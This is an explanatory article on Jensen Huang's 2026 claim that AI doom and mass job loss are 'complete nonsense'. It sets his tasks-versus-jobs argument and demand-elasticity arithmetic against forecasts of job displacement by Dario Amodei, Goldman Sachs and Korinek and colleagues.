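# Jensen Huang's dismissal of AI doom and mass job loss as "complete nonsense"

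## What Huang said in July 2026

Jensen Huang, a Taiwan-born engineer, co-founded the American chipmaker Nvidia in 1993 and was its chief executive until November 2026. In an interview published by the news site Axios on 23 July 2026, he said predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs were "complete nonsense". People in the AI industry, including the head of a company that Nvidia supplies, had made versions of both predictions. Officials in Washington were then deciding how tightly to control the most capable AI systems, and Huang wanted them to disregard both predictions.

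Mike Allen of Axios interviewed Huang for an hour in Fort Worth, Texas, for a video series called "Behind the Curtain". The occasion was the opening of a new phase of a factory where Wistron, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes AI infrastructure systems for Nvidia. *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, one of Axios' written accounts of the conversation, quotes Huang dismissing both predictions. "The fact that this is going to be the end of humanity," he said, "it's complete nonsense." He went on, "The fact that this is going to destroy half of the American jobs is ..." Axios also paraphrased him as saying that scaring workers and companies away from using AI is the greater danger.

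The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* also quotes Huang as saying that "it's fine to warn people" but "absolutely inappropriate to make things up". He counted talk of machine consciousness as made up, along with talk of a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human control. When Allen asked why people in Asia feel so much better about AI, Huang answered that doomers spend too long on "science fiction outcomes" because it "makes them sound smart". He softened when Allen pressed him on whether he meant other AI executives, and named no company, but he urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He also conceded that call-centre work is "very likely to be highly automated" and that an AI investment bubble "will come someday".

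### Nvidia and its chief executive

Nvidia designs processors. For years its chips were mainly used to draw the graphics in computer games, which requires many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it performs well on examples. Both training and running a model require the same kind of arithmetic as graphics, on a vast scale. Nvidia now sells complete systems as well as chips. During an earlier interview with Allen, which became Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* in July 2025, Huang pointed to a 70-pound unit that helps power AI models when stacked in racks.

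This business had made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world. Its market value was about $5.27 trillion on 11 September 2026, according to *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了* (艾, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. About $89 billion of the company's $96.2 billion revenue in its latest quarter came from data centres, the warehouses of computers where AI models run.

Huang's opinion therefore moved markets and reached the White House. Axios described his influence with the Trump administration as unusual and noted that the relationship had coincided with policy wins for Nvidia, including permission to resume exports of some AI chips to China. He had a clear commercial interest in the spread of AI. But he was also one of the few people in the industry with both the standing to contradict the leading AI companies and a reason to stay on good terms with them, since Nvidia is a major partner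 and supplier to Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Both companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These models increasingly work as AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step work with little supervision. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the bug. Huang told Allen that he expects a trillion agents to be running at once.

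Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their frontier models private, while developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify the models. (Axios and many officials call such models "open-source.") Chinese companies had released strong open-weight models. The day before the interview appeared, a White House official alleged that one of these companies, the startup Moonshot AI, had built its Kimi model by copying Anthropic's technology and had probably trained it on Nvidia chips. Huang was therefore speaking during a policy dispute that involved his own company's products.

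### What exactly he denied

Huang dismissed AI doom and mass job loss together as "complete nonsense," and most of the coverage also treated them together. The two predictions have little else in common. Testing either one requires knowing what AI is supposed to harm, how much of it, and by when.

In July, Huang dismissed the claim that AI would eliminate half of American jobs. That is a much bigger claim than the forecast he had been arguing against for a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. Those junior office and professional jobs are only one part of the workforce, so a person could agree with everything Huang said about jobs in July and still think Amodei is right.

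Huang's denial also blurs a second distinction, between jobs destroyed and net jobs lost. If AI wiped out half of today's jobs and other work replaced them, the prediction he denied would have come true while total employment held steady. In the part of the interview covered by Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026), Huang addressed the net effect, saying that automating tasks is "actually increasing the amount of jobs that the world needs". His case on employment rests on the difference between a task, which in this debate means one activity a worker performs, and a job, which is the whole role, with a purpose that many tasks serve.

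People who study the danger usually speak of existential risk, which covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Huang's phrase "the end of humanity" plainly includes extinction. It is less clear that he also meant to dismiss a future in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them.

He gave no deadline for either prediction, though people who warn of AI doom or mass job loss often do. Amodei's forecast covered a few years, and a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, referred to the end of the decade. An undated denial is stronger than a dated one because it has to hold for 2050 as well as 2030.

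Huang denied that these things are "going to" happen, but Amodei's forecast, as Axios reported it, was about what AI "could" do. Coxon also used "could" in September. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in ten does not think it is going to happen, and would agree with Huang that far. They would still reject "complete nonsense", because a one-in-ten chance of extinction is an enormous risk.

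### Before and after the interview

The July remarks belong to a run of statements that began more than a year earlier and changed in wording as it went along.

**June and July 2025.** At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, Huang said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, 11 June). Anthropic responded that Amodei "stands by these positions", in a statement published by Fortune (2025). A month later Huang gave Allen a longer and friendlier answer. He called Amodei and the other executives issuing warnings "really, really consequential and smart people" and accepted that "some people will lose jobs", but said he did not know why AI companies were "trying to scare us". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the technology's producers are obliged to be open about its likely effects. Huang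 and Amodei both expected AI to become smarter than humans soon, Axios noted, but they disagreed about what would follow.

Huang's tone hardened in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 May that he thought it important to advocate for guard rails, but found it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI will threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate 50% of entry-level jobs. Here he did reject a figure close to Amodei's. He blamed such claims on chief executives who "adopt a God complex", and included himself among those at risk.

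Huang had used the phrase "complete nonsense" before the Axios interview. On 1 June 2026, on stage at Computex, a computer trade show in Taipei, he applied it to jobs alone: "People talk about AI reducing jobs—complete nonsense." This is his broadest denial about work, because it rules out any reduction. But his evidence was narrow. He spoke of companies hiring more software engineers, and PC Gamer's *'People talk about AI reducing jobs, complete nonsense'* (2026) objected that software engineering hardly represents the rest of the labour market. A call-centre worker who loses a job to AI may have no easy way into a technology career.

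In mid-June Huang gave an interview to the Associated Press in Sherman, Texas, which Fortune (2026) republished. The agency wrote that he had come to feel obliged to respond to critics who warn of job losses and threats to humanity. In the Fort Worth interview five weeks later, he denied both claims together. On the weekend after that interview was published, Fortune (2026) reported, he told young founders at an event run by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley startup accelerator, that "the narrative about AI destroying jobs is exactly backwards". He said that every job would change and many tasks would disappear.

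By September 2026, the argument had moved to extinction. Coxon had just left Anthropic, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "This is not a marketing stunt." At a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco on 10 September, Huang offered a commercial explanation for the alarm: "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" The headline of Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) applied this to AI fears in general, but Huang's quoted words were about cybersecurity, where he said companies were about to launch products. He did not claim in those remarks that Coxon or anyone else had invented the danger of extinction to sell software.

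On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for pacing (deliberately slowing or staging the development of more capable AI), Huang appeared at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. President Trump telephoned him on stage and called the fear of an AI takeover "a hoax". According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), Huang broadly agreed and said that the panic had set up a false choice between fast innovation and safety. His remarks apart from the call were milder than Trump's. According to Scribner's *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026), he praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that whistleblowers' warnings deserve to be taken seriously. He said predictions that AI could end the world were "not grounded in science", but that AI executives who feel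 their company is "out of control" should pause or pace its work.

**18 to 20 September 2026.** CBS News released an excerpt of an interview with Huang on the Friday and scheduled the full interview for the Sunday. Huang said the industry should develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reported that he gave a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030, the first time in this series of remarks that he had put a number on the danger. He also said that AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026).

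The CBS statement is stronger than the July one because zero leaves no room for doubt, while "complete nonsense" might be read as a figure of speech. But its 2030 deadline also makes it weaker, since it limits the denial to about four years.

Huang's "pace" remark came four days before he said "as fast as we can" in the CBS interview. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) treats the second remark as a reversal, but mistakenly puts the first in August in its headline and "weeks" before the interview in its text. The article also says Huang made the first remark at the All-In Summit, where he appeared on Monday 14 September. Scribner reported the remark for Axios that day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, reported it the next morning for The Next Web, which is also Dina's outlet.

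So a gradual hardening of Huang's views is a poor explanation. He may have been answering two different questions: what a company should do once it feels it has lost control, and how fast everyone else should go. Dina noted that Huang also told CBS the industry would never ship products before they were ready. The two positions are consistent if most AI companies are in control of what they are building, which Huang seems to have assumed and Coxon and Amodei doubted.

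Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. His resignation followed press reports about his conduct (Revell, 2026, *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO*). The board appointed Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer since 2013, as interim chief executive and began a search for a permanent successor. Kress also kept her finance post. Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

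## Huang's argument that AI adds jobs

Huang has made his argument about tasks and jobs in much the same words on many stages. He gave one of the fullest versions in May 2026, when the broadcaster Becky Quick interviewed him at an event of the Milken Institute, an economic think tank in California. The argument has five steps:

1. A job has a purpose, and many tasks serve that purpose.
2. AI automates some of the tasks but leaves the purpose in place.
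3. Each worker can then produce more, at a lower cost per unit.
4. People want more of the product than they are getting, so they take up the extra output.
5. Employers who can sell more hire more workers.

### From tasks to hiring

Huang repeatedly cites radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*, Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly.

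Huang thinks the forecast was right about the technology. In a March 2026 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he said that computer vision became superhuman in about 2019 or 2020. But in his account, radiologists who got through scans faster could see more patients, so hospitals earned more money and wanted more radiologists. He thinks the forecasters confused one task with the whole job. In the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, he said a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and help treat patients, and "Studying the scan is just a task you do." He made the same point about his own job, saying that he spends his whole working day typing and talking, that computers now do both superhumanly well, and that he works harder than ever.

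The distinction is sound, but we can't use it to tell which jobs are safe. Anyone can describe a job's purpose broadly enough that no machine seems to threaten it. A call-centre worker's purpose is to solve customers' problems, yet Huang expects AI to take over most of that work. It is more useful to ask how much of the work AI cannot do, and whether an employer needs a person to do it. Radiologists do well on that test because they also consult other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures by hand, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes.

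Most of the weight falls on unmet demand. At the startup event run by Y Combinator in July 2026, Huang explained the growth in radiology by saying that "the backlog of patients is incredibly high". He said the same of software, where companies have a "backlog of ideas" that they could not previously afford to build. The AI Corner's *Jensen Huang Bet Wrong, Told the Truth*, a newsletter's summary of the talk, extends the reasoning to law firms and their paralegals. (Whether these occupations have really grown as he says is a matter for the employment figures.)

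The two backlogs differ because a queue of patients is finite. If each radiologist reads more scans, the existing staff will shorten the queue, and a hospital has a reason to hire only while another radiologist would bring in more than they cost. Huang supplies that reason when he says that radiology departments have become profitable. Once the queue is gone, though, the hospital needs only enough people to handle new patients. A backlog of ideas may never run out, which is probably why Huang relies on it when he moves from hospitals to the whole economy.

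Huang supports the economy-wide version of his argument with history. He told CNN in July 2025 that productivity and employment had both risen over the last 300 years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*). The population also grew over those centuries, so a rising number of jobs is weak evidence by itself. His better point, made to Axios the same month, is that mechanised farming did not leave everybody without work.

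But the farming example supports a different claim from the radiology one. Farm machinery removed most farm jobs in rich countries, and the workers, or their children, found other work. Radiology is supposed to show that automation adds jobs within the occupation it touches. Huang moves freely between the two claims, though they need different evidence. AI could shrink paralegal work, for example, without shrinking total employment, provided that the people it displaces can do the jobs that are in demand next.

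### Three trillion dollars of salaries

At Computex on 1 June 2026, Huang said the world has about 30 million software developers, who earn about $100,000 a year each, or $3 trillion in total. With AI, he said, they can produce $9 trillion worth of work for the same pay. "Why wouldn't you want to hire more software engineers?" he asked.

The multiplier of three seems to come from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. A commit is a batch of changes that a developer, or an AI agent, saves to a project. According to Nvidia's recap of the speech, commits nearly tripled in the first few months of 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the same rise took from 2023 to early 2026, and added that the number of professional developers had not tripled. Either way, Huang treats three times the commits as three times the output. IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Job-Loss Fears 'Complete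 Nonsense'* (2026) interprets the claim as one engineer with AI doing the work of three.

Commits measure activity, and an agent that saves its work often will produce many of them, some worth nothing. Even if output has tripled, the $9 trillion figure values all of it at the old price. When something becomes three times as plentiful, its price usually falls. If the price of software fell to a third, the tripled output would sell for $3 trillion, which is what the developers already earn.

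Huang partly acknowledged this on stage. "If that line was flat," he said of the rise in output, "then obviously people will hire fewer software engineers" (full passage in PC Gamer). So he accepts that hiring depends on growth in engineers' output, but he did not say how much growth is needed to keep hiring from falling.

### How much demand has to grow

Suppose AI multiplies output per worker by A. If labour is the only cost and wages stay the same, each unit costs 1/A of what it did, and competition pushes the price down to match.

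How much more people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e stays constant as the price falls, buyers end up taking A^e times as much as before. Each worker makes A times as much, so employers need A^e divided by A as many workers:

employment after ÷ employment before = A^(e−1)

Employment grows if e is above 1 and shrinks if e is below 1. At exactly 1, the extra sales and the extra productivity cancel out. Here is the result for Huang's own case, with A = 3 and 30 million developers at $100,000 each:

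| Elasticity (e) | Software bought, compared with before | Change in employment | Developers employed | Total spent on software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | down about 42% | 17 million | $1.7 trillion |
| 1 | 3 times | none | 30 million | $3 trillion |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times | up about 73% | 52 million | $5.2 trillion |

Buyers would spend the full $9 trillion only if e were 2, and the world would then employ 90 million developers. That may happen, but it depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, and the commit counts contain no information about that.

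In the top row, buyers want 73% more software than before, and 42% of the developers still lose their jobs. This undercuts Huang's argument, because the conditions under which he says he would be wrong are far stricter than they need to be. "If the world runs out of ideas, then productivity gains translates to job loss," he told CNN. At the Milken Institute he said that if the work we want done today were all that humanity would ever want, "then I'll concede". But jobs are lost even when demand keeps growing, if it grows more slowly than output per worker.

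Huang's talk of ideas does point to new uses for software, which the formula leaves out. They could make people buy more software at every price, as well as when it gets cheaper. If new uses multiply demand by D, employment changes by a factor of D × A^(e−1), and even with e at 0.5, a D of more than about 1.7 would be enough to save the developers' jobs. But new uses take time to find, and companies take time to build products around them, so the outcome depends partly on whether D or A grows faster. Quick asked him whether the speed of the change could cause a bigger dislocation than in the past, and he replied by describing how many people the AI industry was hiring.

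#### What the formula takes for granted

Labour is rarely the only cost. Suppose it makes up half the cost of a medical scan, and the machine, the building and the AI software make up the rest. Tripling output per worker then lowers the price by a third instead of two-thirds, and employment rises only if e is above about 2.7. The threshold is similarly high for any business where wages are a modest share of costs.

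The savings also have to reach buyers. A company with little competition might keep its price the same, sell the same amount and employ a third as many people. Its owners would spend or invest the extra profit, which could create jobs in other industries but wouldn't help the workers it let go. Huang's hospital example is an exception that supports his argument, because patients are already waiting at the current price and a hospital can treat more of them without making treatment cheaper.

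Finally, people must still be doing whatever AI has not automated. Huang explained the arithmetic to Fridman when talking about chips. If computation takes up half of a workload, speeding it up a million times only makes the whole workload run twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as it did. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The same holds for an occupation. If AI takes over half of a worker's hours, A is 2. If it takes over two-thirds, A is 3, and if it takes over nine-tenths, A is 10.

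As long as e stays above 1, each of those steps adds jobs. But once AI can do the last tenth, the employer needs nobody. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because an occupation could grow for years as AI took over more of it and then collapse. Huang's argument predicts the rising number of radiologists, but the number would also rise if the occupation were partway along that path.

Huang comes closest to explaining why people will keep a share of the work in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, where he calls intelligence "a commodity" and distinguishes it from character, determination and compassion. About 60 people report directly to him, and he says all of them are better than he is in their own fields, yet he is the one directing them. In the same interview he said "I think we've achieved AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which Fridman had defined for their discussion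 as an AI system able to start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang's example was a simple app that goes viral and soon folds, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

That reasonably explains why a chief executive might keep their job once intelligence is automated, but it applies much less well to a junior accountant, whose employer is mostly paying for intelligence.

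He also told Fridman that the number of people able to code had probably gone from 30 million to 1 billion, because describing what you want in ordinary language is now enough. In his examples, a carpenter with AI can also design the house, and an accountant can also be a financial adviser. He presents this as good news for workers, and it may be for the carpenter. The effect on the 30 million who could already code is mixed. Some of the billion will discover things they want built and hire a professional to build them properly, while others will stop paying professionals for work they can now do themselves.

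### What Huang concedes

None of the following is hidden in small print. Huang volunteers most of it, often in the same breath as the optimism.

He grants that AI will take over some jobs almost entirely. In the Fort Worth interview he named call centres, although he maintains that human judgement remains indispensable, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026). More generally, he told Fridman that people are very likely to face disruption "if your job is the task". At the Milken event he gave the example of a restaurant receptionist who answers the phone to take reservations. He said AI can do that now, so the receptionist can look after a customer instead. This works in a restaurant because there are customers in the room, but a call-centre worker has no customers on site to look after.

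This concession makes the distinction between tasks and jobs a matter of degree, and leaves open how many jobs consist almost entirely of one task. If a large share of entry-level white-collar jobs do, Amodei's forecast for those jobs could come true even if Huang's account of radiology is correct.

When Axios asked about long-haul trucking in 2025, Huang imagined trucks driving themselves between cities while the drivers worked short routes and slept at home. That does sound like a better job. But if driving between cities takes up two-thirds of a driver's hours, the same freight would need only a third of the drivers. All the drivers would keep their work only if cheaper haulage tripled the amount of freight.

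He also accepts that some jobs will vanish. "Some jobs will be lost, some jobs will be created," he said at a Milken Institute (2025) event that May, and he repeated the point in January 2026. His sweeping denial at Computex can therefore only be about the total number of jobs. Even if that total holds steady, some of the people who have to change occupations will end up with lower pay or no job. He has said little about what should happen to them beyond advising them to learn to use AI.

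Along with that advice, Huang also concedes, usually as reassurance, that workers can lose their jobs to people who use AI. In 2025 he told the Milken audience that they would not lose their jobs to an AI but "to somebody who uses AI". He told Fridman that he would hire a graduate who was expert in AI over one who was not, whether the job was in accounting, law or customer service. In the 2026 Milken Institute conversation he called the effect on graduates without those skills "a classic job dislocation".

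Losing a job to a colleague who uses AI is little different from losing it to the software itself. Suppose one AI user can do the work of three people. An employer with no extra demand to meet will keep that person and let the other two go. If all three had learned to use AI, two would still be surplus. Learning AI improves a worker's chances against other workers, but the number of jobs depends on demand. Huang's advice to learn AI can therefore be excellent for each person who follows it without affecting total employment.

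### Building the data centres

Huang's second argument for job growth is that people have to build the physical infrastructure AI needs. This argument does not depend on elasticity of demand. He told Quick that the industry needs chip plants, computer plants and "AI factories", Nvidia's name for data centres, in the United States. He put the possible investment at several trillion dollars. The construction includes the Wistron plant in Fort Worth, where he spoke with Axios. It also includes new electricity supply, since data centre operators are willing to pay for power stations and a more modern grid.

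The jobs Huang describes are mostly skilled manual work. He told Britain's Channel 4 in 2025 that electricians, plumbers and carpenters would see a boom, and that "we're going to need hundreds of thousands of them". He credits himself with some of the growth, saying that after Trump took office he promised suppliers half a trillion dollars of orders, and they came to America to build.

This is a good deal more concrete than a backlog of ideas. Somebody has to pour the concrete, and no one disputes that they get paid for it. The weakness is how long the work lasts. Huang told Quick that the investment had created "hundreds of thousands of jobs for the next four or five years", which is a construction boom with an end date. Axios made a similar point in its report on the July interview: many of the building jobs are temporary, and a finished data centre keeps far fewer permanent workers. To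 hold on to the builders, the industry would have to keep building at the same rate indefinitely, and Huang himself expects an AI investment bubble at some point. (His claim that manufacturing jobs have already grown by some 50% is another one for the employment figures.)

Huang also counts investment in AI companies as a source of jobs. He told Quick that investors had put $100 billion into start-ups in the previous year, and said, "Those all went to jobs." The money can't all have gone to jobs, because AI companies also spend heavily on computing, and a good part of that spending goes to Nvidia. Earlier in the same conversation, Huang had said that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing for capacity".

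The building boom is a poor answer to fears about office work. Investors are paying for data centres because they expect customers to pay for AI. Some of those customers will use it to produce more, as Huang predicts, and others will use it to cut their payroll. Either use would justify the investment, so the construction is no evidence of which is happening in offices.

AI could also do the factory jobs. In July 2025, Huang suggested that robots could help fill a shortage of 30 to 40 million skilled workers, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. A year later in Fort Worth, he expected useful robots in perhaps three to four years, according to The Next Web. On that timetable, they would arrive before the four or five years of building work ended.

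## The case that AI will remove jobs on a large scale

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He was thinking of technology, finance, law, consulting and similar fields, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The five years end in May 2030, so it is too early to say the forecast has failed.

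Amodei expected the economy to grow even as people lost their jobs. In one scenario he described, cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. Huang's reply that AI will raise output therefore does not rebut Amodei's forecast of job losses.

### How many jobs the forecast covers

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* classes 62.2% of American workers as knowledge workers, meaning people in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The share who are entry-level depends on the definition. If it is between a fifth and a third, then half of those entry-level jobs, the proportion Amodei gave, would be 6% to 10% of all jobs. In July, Huang denied that half of all jobs would be lost, which is five to eight times as many.

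Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. If the 6% to 10% of jobs in this estimate disappeared and none of the people who held them found other work, it would rise to between 10% and 15%. It would reach the forecast's 20% only if AI also removed many other jobs or the layoffs weakened the rest of the economy.

Some of the confusion comes from retellings. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) and The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* both left out "entry-level" and reported that Amodei had warned about half of all white-collar jobs. Even that would be only about 31% of American jobs. Huang exaggerated the forecast further in Paris in June 2025, when, according to Nolan, he said Amodei believed that "everyone will lose their jobs".

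A few prominent people have gone further than Amodei. Rogelberg cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as saying that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months, though that is a claim about what the technology can do, not how many people will lose their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton and the US senator Bernie Sanders have both warned of mass unemployment, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. In October 2025 Sanders's committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, after asking ChatGPT to judge which occupations were at risk. That is more than half of all American jobs, so the prediction Huang denied did have a prominent backer, though it came from a senator's office and not from the AI executives Huang had spent the previous year arguing with.

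Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that AI could displace about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, over a decade, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. That is close to the number of jobs in Amodei's forecast, but over twice as long a period. The forecasts also differ on what happens to workers next, since those Briggs counts as displaced may soon find other jobs.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI is poised to wipe out "countless" jobs, according to a summary by Axios. The summary includes no figure to compare with the others.

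### Whether the forecasters have backed down

Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in July 2026 that Amodei had walked back his prediction and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backpedalled too. That is accurate for Altman, who told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia in May 2026 that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He had tried letting AI handle his messages but went back to answering them himself because he cared about dealing with people. He said the danger to jobs might still arrive, however.

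Amodei's statements about AI and jobs have varied. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". At a New York press briefing in May, he sounded much more like Huang, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, and that part will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he also cited the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, and the hope is that cheaper office work will likewise increase demand for office workers. But Amodei immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption".

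A month later, Amodei returned to the warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that there is "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone does to prevent it, and that such loss may be intrinsic to a technology that replicates human thinking so broadly. The Fortune article was therefore already out of date about his view when it appeared.

Amodei has dropped his earlier numbers. The essay's discussion of job loss gives no percentage or deadline. A companion page, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes measures for unemployment of 5% and of 10%, and separately considers what governments should do if AI becomes a general substitute for labour. In November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs, a far weaker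 claim than his earlier figure of half. In early December he said that employment risks could limit how quickly the United States deploys AI, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*.

Rogelberg and Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) both noted that the softer talk came as OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public. Those plans may have influenced Altman, but they don't explain Amodei's softer talk very well, since he returned to warning of lasting job loss while the share sale was still to come.

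### A machine that can learn the new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe the economy as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. They call it displacement when automation takes tasks away from people, and reinstatement when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, restoring demand for labour. On this view, people stayed employed through two centuries of mechanisation partly because each machine could do only a few tasks. A tractor could plough, but it couldn't do the factory and office work that former farm workers moved into.

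The strongest case for mass job loss is that AI could end this pattern. A system that can learn almost any mental task can also learn the new tasks that appear after it has taken over the old ones. A company with a new idea could then carry it out by running more AI, and would have no reason to hire people.

Huang's appeal to an endless backlog of ideas doesn't answer this. Amodei can agree that ideas are unlimited and that people will want far more of everything. He only has to reject Huang's last step, that employers who can sell more will hire more workers. Once AI can do all the extra work, employers won't need more workers, however much demand grows as prices fall.

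Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put this disagreement into a single number. They work for or with Anthropic's research institute, and their model of the American economy to 2030 builds on Acemoglu and Restrepo's. The number, written ρ, is how many new human tasks appear for each task that AI automates:

net share of human tasks lost = (1 − ρ) × share of human tasks automated

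If ρ is 1, people gain a task for every one they lose, and the net loss is zero however much AI automates. If ρ is 0, every automated task is a permanent loss. Here are their three scenarios for 2030, with the net loss worked out from the formula:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of human tasks done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that automated outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
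| New human tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net share of human tasks lost | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| Change in knowledge-work employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Output in the extreme scenario is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but total income from work is almost unchanged. Nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and computers. Electricians, nurses and others outside knowledge work earn about a third more than they would without AI, while knowledge workers earn about a tenth less.

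Even in this scenario, unemployment only reaches the lower end of Amodei's range. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to the scenario, and they chose the value of ρ instead of deriving it. The model therefore shows what would happen if AI took the new tasks, but it isn't evidence that AI will take them. Several other assumptions also get harsher from left to right in the table, so ρ alone doesn't account for the jump in unemployment. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, and some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. More than one thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

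#### Whether full automation would also lower wages

In a 2024 working paper, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled an economy in which machines gradually take over more complex tasks (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024). In their model, wages depend on a race between automation and the build-up of capital, such as machines and buildings, which makes the remaining workers more productive. If automation is slow enough, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. But if the complexity of tasks people can do has a limit, and machines pass it, wages collapse.

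Other work by Korinek is less definite. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly speed up growth and shrink workers' share of income. Wages could still rise or fall, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a vastly larger economy.

According to an old argument from comparative advantage, people would still have work even if AI were better than them at everything, because computing power would be limited and it would make sense to use it where AI's lead was greatest. Amodei thinks the pace of AI may overwhelm this effect. Even if everyone had a job, the pay could be too low to live on, since an employer who can buy a year of AI bookkeeping for $1,000 has little reason to pay a human bookkeeper more for the same work.

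### Why speed matters

Faster job losses cause more unemployment at any one time, even if the economy loses the same number of jobs in total and eventually creates the same number of new ones. Suppose each of Goldman's 15 million displaced workers needs eight months to find another job, the median guess in a survey of American adults by Korinek and colleagues. If AI displaces them evenly over ten years, about 1 million are out of work because of AI at any one time, or 0.6% of the workforce. Displacing them over two years raises that to 5 million, or 3%.

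The real difference would probably be larger, because people who lose their jobs at the same time compete for the same vacancies. If the search took 16 months instead of eight, the two-year case would add six percentage points to unemployment, enough to reach the bottom of Amodei's range. A lawyer who has to retrain as an electrician could easily need that long.

Amodei's remark about speed is important to his case because Huang's historical examples mostly concern changes that took decades, which gave workers a generation or more to adjust.

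The effect on knowledge workers also depends on how quickly their wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, wages adjust gradually. If they adjusted at once, unemployment among knowledge workers would be only 2.6%, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI, so counting only lost jobs would miss nearly all of the damage. If wages barely moved, unemployment in that group would reach 24%.

### How juniors can lose out while employment holds

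Axios described the sequence that Amodei and others fear, in which companies stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and only later replace their remaining workers with AI. The first two stages would hurt people looking for their first job much more than people who already have one.

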